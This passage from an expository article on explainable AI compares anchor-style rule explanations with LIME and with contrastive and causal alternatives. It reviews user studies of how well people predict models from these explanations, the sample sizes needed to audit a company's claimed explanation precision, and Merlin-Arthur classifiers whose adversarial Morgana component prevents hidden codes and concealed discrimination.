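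A feature's presence in an explanation is better evidence, but still not conclusive. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules predicts that a released prisoner will be re-arrested if he is male, black and unmarried, has one to five prior offences, and committed a crime that wasn't against property. They conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions, because race and gender appear prominently in such rules. The conclusion is plausible, but a search that never removes features can leave unnecessary ones in a rule. A direct test would be to change only the person's race and measure how often the model's prediction changes.

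Two explanations can support opposite decisions for the same person. Suppose that a rule for approval and a rule for refusal each have precision 0.95 and each apply to 10% of applicants. Anyone who fits both rules is an exception to one of them. The exceptions to each rule are 0.5% of all applicants, so at most 1% of applicants, or a tenth of those each rule covers, can fit both. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely in practice, and suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. If both rules in this example had precision 0.99, at most a fiftieth of the people each rule covers could fit both.

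### What would change the decision?

Refused applicants usually want to know how to get a different answer, but they can't learn this from a sufficient reason. The original loan model, which requires an income and either low debt or a job, refuses an applicant who has no income, no job and high debt. The lack of an income is a sufficient reason for the refusal. But if this applicant gains an income and still has no job and high debt, the model will refuse again.

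A contrastive reason answers the other question. It is a set of features that can change the label when they change and all the others stay as they are. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a probabilistic version, in which the label must change with probability at least $\tau$ when the features in $S$ vary at random:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\,f(z) \ne f(x) \;\big|\; z_{\bar S} = x_{\bar S}\,\big] \ge \tau.$$

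Here $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The left-hand side equals $1 - \mathrm{prec}(\bar S)$, so any method that can estimate precision can also estimate this probability. For the refused applicant, with all inputs weighted equally, the two measures give very different results:

| Features in $S$ | Precision of their current values as a reason for the refusal | Probability of approval if they vary |
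|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0 |
| LowDebt | 0.75 | 0 |
| LowDebt, Job | 1 | 0 |
| Income, LowDebt | 1 | 0.25 |
| Income, LowDebt, Job | 1 | 0.375 |

The probabilities in the last column are low because the features vary at random and may return to their old values. An applicant who deliberately finds an income and pays off the debt is certain to be approved. When advising an applicant, whether an achievable change would lead to approval therefore matters more than how often a random change does.

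Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe a neural network that classified a film review as positive. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". They changed several words in the review, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and asked people whether the prediction would change. It changed to negative, but the anchor was no help in predicting this because it describes only reviews that contain "bittersweet". Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will have to distinguish between sufficient and necessary factors.

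### Which feature caused it?

Even a sufficient reason with precision 1 may not identify the cause of a decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Her bad credit was sufficient for rejection, but it can't have been the cause, since the bank never looked at it.

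Yet {woman} and {bad credit} are both sufficient reasons with precision 1, because the bank approves only men with good credit. Black-box queries can't show which one caused Alice's rejection either, because they return only the bank's decisions. A bank that checked credit first, and gender only if the credit was good, would make the same decision for every possible applicant, but it would have rejected Alice because of her credit.

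The simplest causal test, which changes one feature at a time, also fails. The bank would still have rejected Alice if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so the test implies that neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. Philosophers and computer scientists who study "actual causality" solve this by holding some facts about the process fixed. Here, the fixed fact is that Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If she had been a man and still had not failed a credit check, she would have received the loan, so her gender was the cause.

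Urbaniak and colleagues turn this idea into a score called probabilistic causal impact. It accounts for both whether the outcome would have persisted if a feature had stayed as it was and whether the outcome would have changed if someone had changed the feature. The score averages over different choices of which other facts to hold fixed. When they hold nothing fixed, the score ranks Alice's credit above her gender, a mistake they also find in SHAP.

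To compute the score, an analyst needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different circumstances, and must choose how to weight each set of fixed facts. The score depends on these weights much as precision depends on $D$. Precision needs no causal model, which is also why it can be high for a feature like History, which the loan model never uses.

### Do explanations help people predict the model?

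Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course could use anchors as intended. For a census model and a recidivism model, each student first saw ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's output for ten new people. They then repeated the task after seeing one explanation, and again after two. Each student used anchors for one model and LIME for the other. A similar test used a model that answers questions about two photographs.

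The students could answer "I don't know", and the instructions were to make a prediction only if they were very confident. Each cell shows the share of cases in which they made a prediction, followed by the share of those predictions that were right:

| | Census | Recidivism | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80%, 55% | 64%, 83% | 40%, 62% | 31%, 68% |
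| One LIME explanation | 89%, 68% | 55%, 98% | 72%, 58% | 54%, 76% |
| One anchor | 43%, 100% | 25%, 98% | 32%, 93% | 27%, 99% |
| Two LIME explanations | 79%, 90% | 63%, 73% | – | – |
| Two anchors | 62%, 87% | 45%, 96% | – | – |

Anchors mainly helped students know when not to guess. After seeing one explanation of the census model, students were right in 43% of all cases and never wrong with an anchor, compared with about 61% right and 28% wrong with LIME. LIME led to more correct predictions in all six comparisons, but students usually made far fewer mistakes with anchors. They were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per census prediction compared with 28 for LIME, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

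Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit in a stricter experiment. They tested 32 undergraduates on film reviews and census data, using anchors, LIME and three other kinds of explanation. There were two tasks:

- In the forward task, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
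- In the counterfactual task, they predicted how the model would label an altered version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

As controls, the experiment required people to answer every question and included a first round that measured how much they had learned from the examples alone. People also could not succeed by guessing the true label, because the model was wrong on half of the inputs.

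| | Change in accuracy with anchors, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Census data | +5.0 | −3.6 to +13.6 |
| Forward task | +0.9 | −9.6 to +11.3 |
| Counterfactual task | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect. LIME's 11-point improvement in accuracy on census data was significant. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Hase and Bansal required an answer even when no anchor applied, which removed the main advantage that anchors had shown in the first study. Requiring an answer every time is a fair test of whether someone understands the whole model, but it is harsh on anchors if the person only wants to know when a rule applies.

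Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Higher ratings did not predict more correct answers, so the preference for anchors in the first study is weak evidence that anchors improve understanding.

In a study of hidden discrimination, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) trained a loan model on census data that made it more likely to approve men. They showed 438 people, most of them not experts in machine learning, seven of its decisions with one of six kinds of explanation. One of the seven scenarios compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions.

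Participants who saw anchors had the lowest average comprehension score, 23.0, compared with 41.2 for LIME. They also perceived less bias than those who saw LIME (11.9 against 14.2) and trusted the model slightly more (53.9 against 50.2).

The comprehension score is partly unfair to anchors because it included questions about which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed the decision each way. An IF-THEN rule doesn't contain that information, so a low score doesn't mean that people misunderstood the rule. But a loan applicant would naturally ask these questions, and the experiment suggests that people who receive only a rule are less likely to notice that a model is biased.

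In another study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand. The study also reports complaints from 12 participants that the rules came without any reasoning.

People may also fill such gaps themselves. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) asked participants about information that an explanation didn't specify, and found that they were similarly confident whether or not they had understood it correctly. The study didn't test rules with a stated precision, but "95%" seems at least as easy to overinterpret. A reader could think it means the chance that the decision was right, or the share of the decision that the listed features account for.

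### What can the recipient check?

A customer who receives only a decision and an explanation can check that the listed values are correct but can't check the explanation's precision, because they have seen no other applicants who match it.

A few acquaintances who match the explanation can sometimes provide strong evidence against its claimed precision. Suppose the bank claims 95% precision, but two of five other matching applicants got the opposite decision. If the five were a random sample, two or more exceptions would occur only 2.3% of the time at 95% precision, but 66% of the time at 60% precision. Confirming the claim would take 59 randomly sampled matching applicants with no exceptions. These calculations don't apply to people who compare notes because they are angry about a refusal, since they are not a random sample.

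A larger group of users could pool its decisions and explanations to estimate the share of explanations whose precision error exceeds a limit $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assume that the company may be dishonest, since it controls both the model and the explainer and can adjust the explanations to make itself look fair. They prove that the number of decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest coverage of any explanation, and that with fewer decisions, some combinations of model and explainer will mislead any auditor at least a third of the time.

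Even if no single region contains enough points for a good estimate, combining rough estimates from thousands of regions might work. To rule this out, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a handful of points in each region gives no information about whether the explanations are acceptable, so combining estimates across regions doesn't help.

They also give a method that works when $\lambda$ is large enough. It splits the decisions in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about

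$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

decisions, where $\epsilon_1$ is the relative tolerance on the limit $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.2$, the second term is 100,000 if every explanation covers at least a tenth of applicants, and about five million if some cover only one in 512.

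A regulator could reach these numbers for a national lender, but a group of customers hardly could. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors for tabular data with few features, but argue that auditing them for images is hopeless because almost no real photograph matches a given anchor.

They also stress that passing such an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. The woman who was told only about her high debt received an explanation with a 5% precision error, which would pass an audit with a 10% limit.

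The proposed solution is an independent auditor with more access to the model. The auditor could generate matching inputs, but a model can behave differently on artificial test inputs than on real ones.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

An earlier proposal avoids the need for matching inputs by changing the classifier. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, train three programs together:

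- **Merlin** sees the whole input and selects a few features that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
- **Morgana** also sees the whole input, but selects features that should lead Arthur to the wrong class.
- **Arthur** sees only the selected features, without knowing who chose them, and either names a class or answers "Don't know".

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a secret code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right. But a patch of sea has a precision of only 0.5, because it appears equally often in both classes. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to such patches, so Merlin has to find features that distinguish boats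 from islands.

Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for the worse of the two classes. For two equally common classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{q}{1-\epsilon_c+q}, \qquad q = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

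An auditor can measure $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ on ordinary test data without modeling $D$ or finding two inputs that share the same features. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating either rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes 4,612 inputs from the relevant class, however small the coverage of the explanations.

The difficulty lies in the other two quantities. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed when a useful feature is available, and is small if Morgana is a much weaker searcher than Merlin. The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ measures how much features spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs of the other.

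Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with a set of 14 pictures for which $\kappa = 6$. One class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, and a seventh with six fish. The other class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and a seventh with all six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two. But each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

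If Arthur fails with Merlin's features 2% of the time and Morgana fools him 2% of the time, the guarantee depends heavily on these quantities:

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.47 |

Nobody currently knows how to confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is, and conjecture that where it is large, Merlin would have difficulty finding the features that exploit it. The guarantee is therefore conditional, but it replaces a model of the whole distribution with two numbers.

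The guarantee also applies only to the average precision over inputs. An average of 0.96 guarantees a precision of at least 0.95 for only a fifth of the inputs, because the other four fifths could all be slightly below 0.95. Precision here is also measured against the true class rather than the classifier's output. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest auditing a company's decisions by treating its past decisions as the true classes, which makes the definition match the one used for black boxes.

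In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, assuming moderate $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, the bound was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels but dropped sharply when he could show only a few, so it was least informative for the shortest explanations. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach by having Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of raw features.

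Another experiment tested whether a company could hide discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues trained the system on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised him for showing sex. When they ignored Morgana, Merlin switched to a code, showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed sex despite a moderate penalty. With a high penalty he hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

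Wäldchen and colleagues had first removed marital status and family relationship from the data, because both correlate strongly with sex. When these features were available, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. Morgana prevents secret codes, but doesn't stop Merlin from using features that are informative about sex in the population. They leave it to society to decide whether relying on such features is discrimination.

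Companies would have to adopt this kind of classifier, since the guarantee doesn't apply to an existing black box. Customers would still depend on an auditor to run a separate Morgana against the company's Arthur. If that Morgana is much weaker than the company's Merlin, $\alpha$ is small, and a low rate of successful attacks is no evidence that the explanations are precise.
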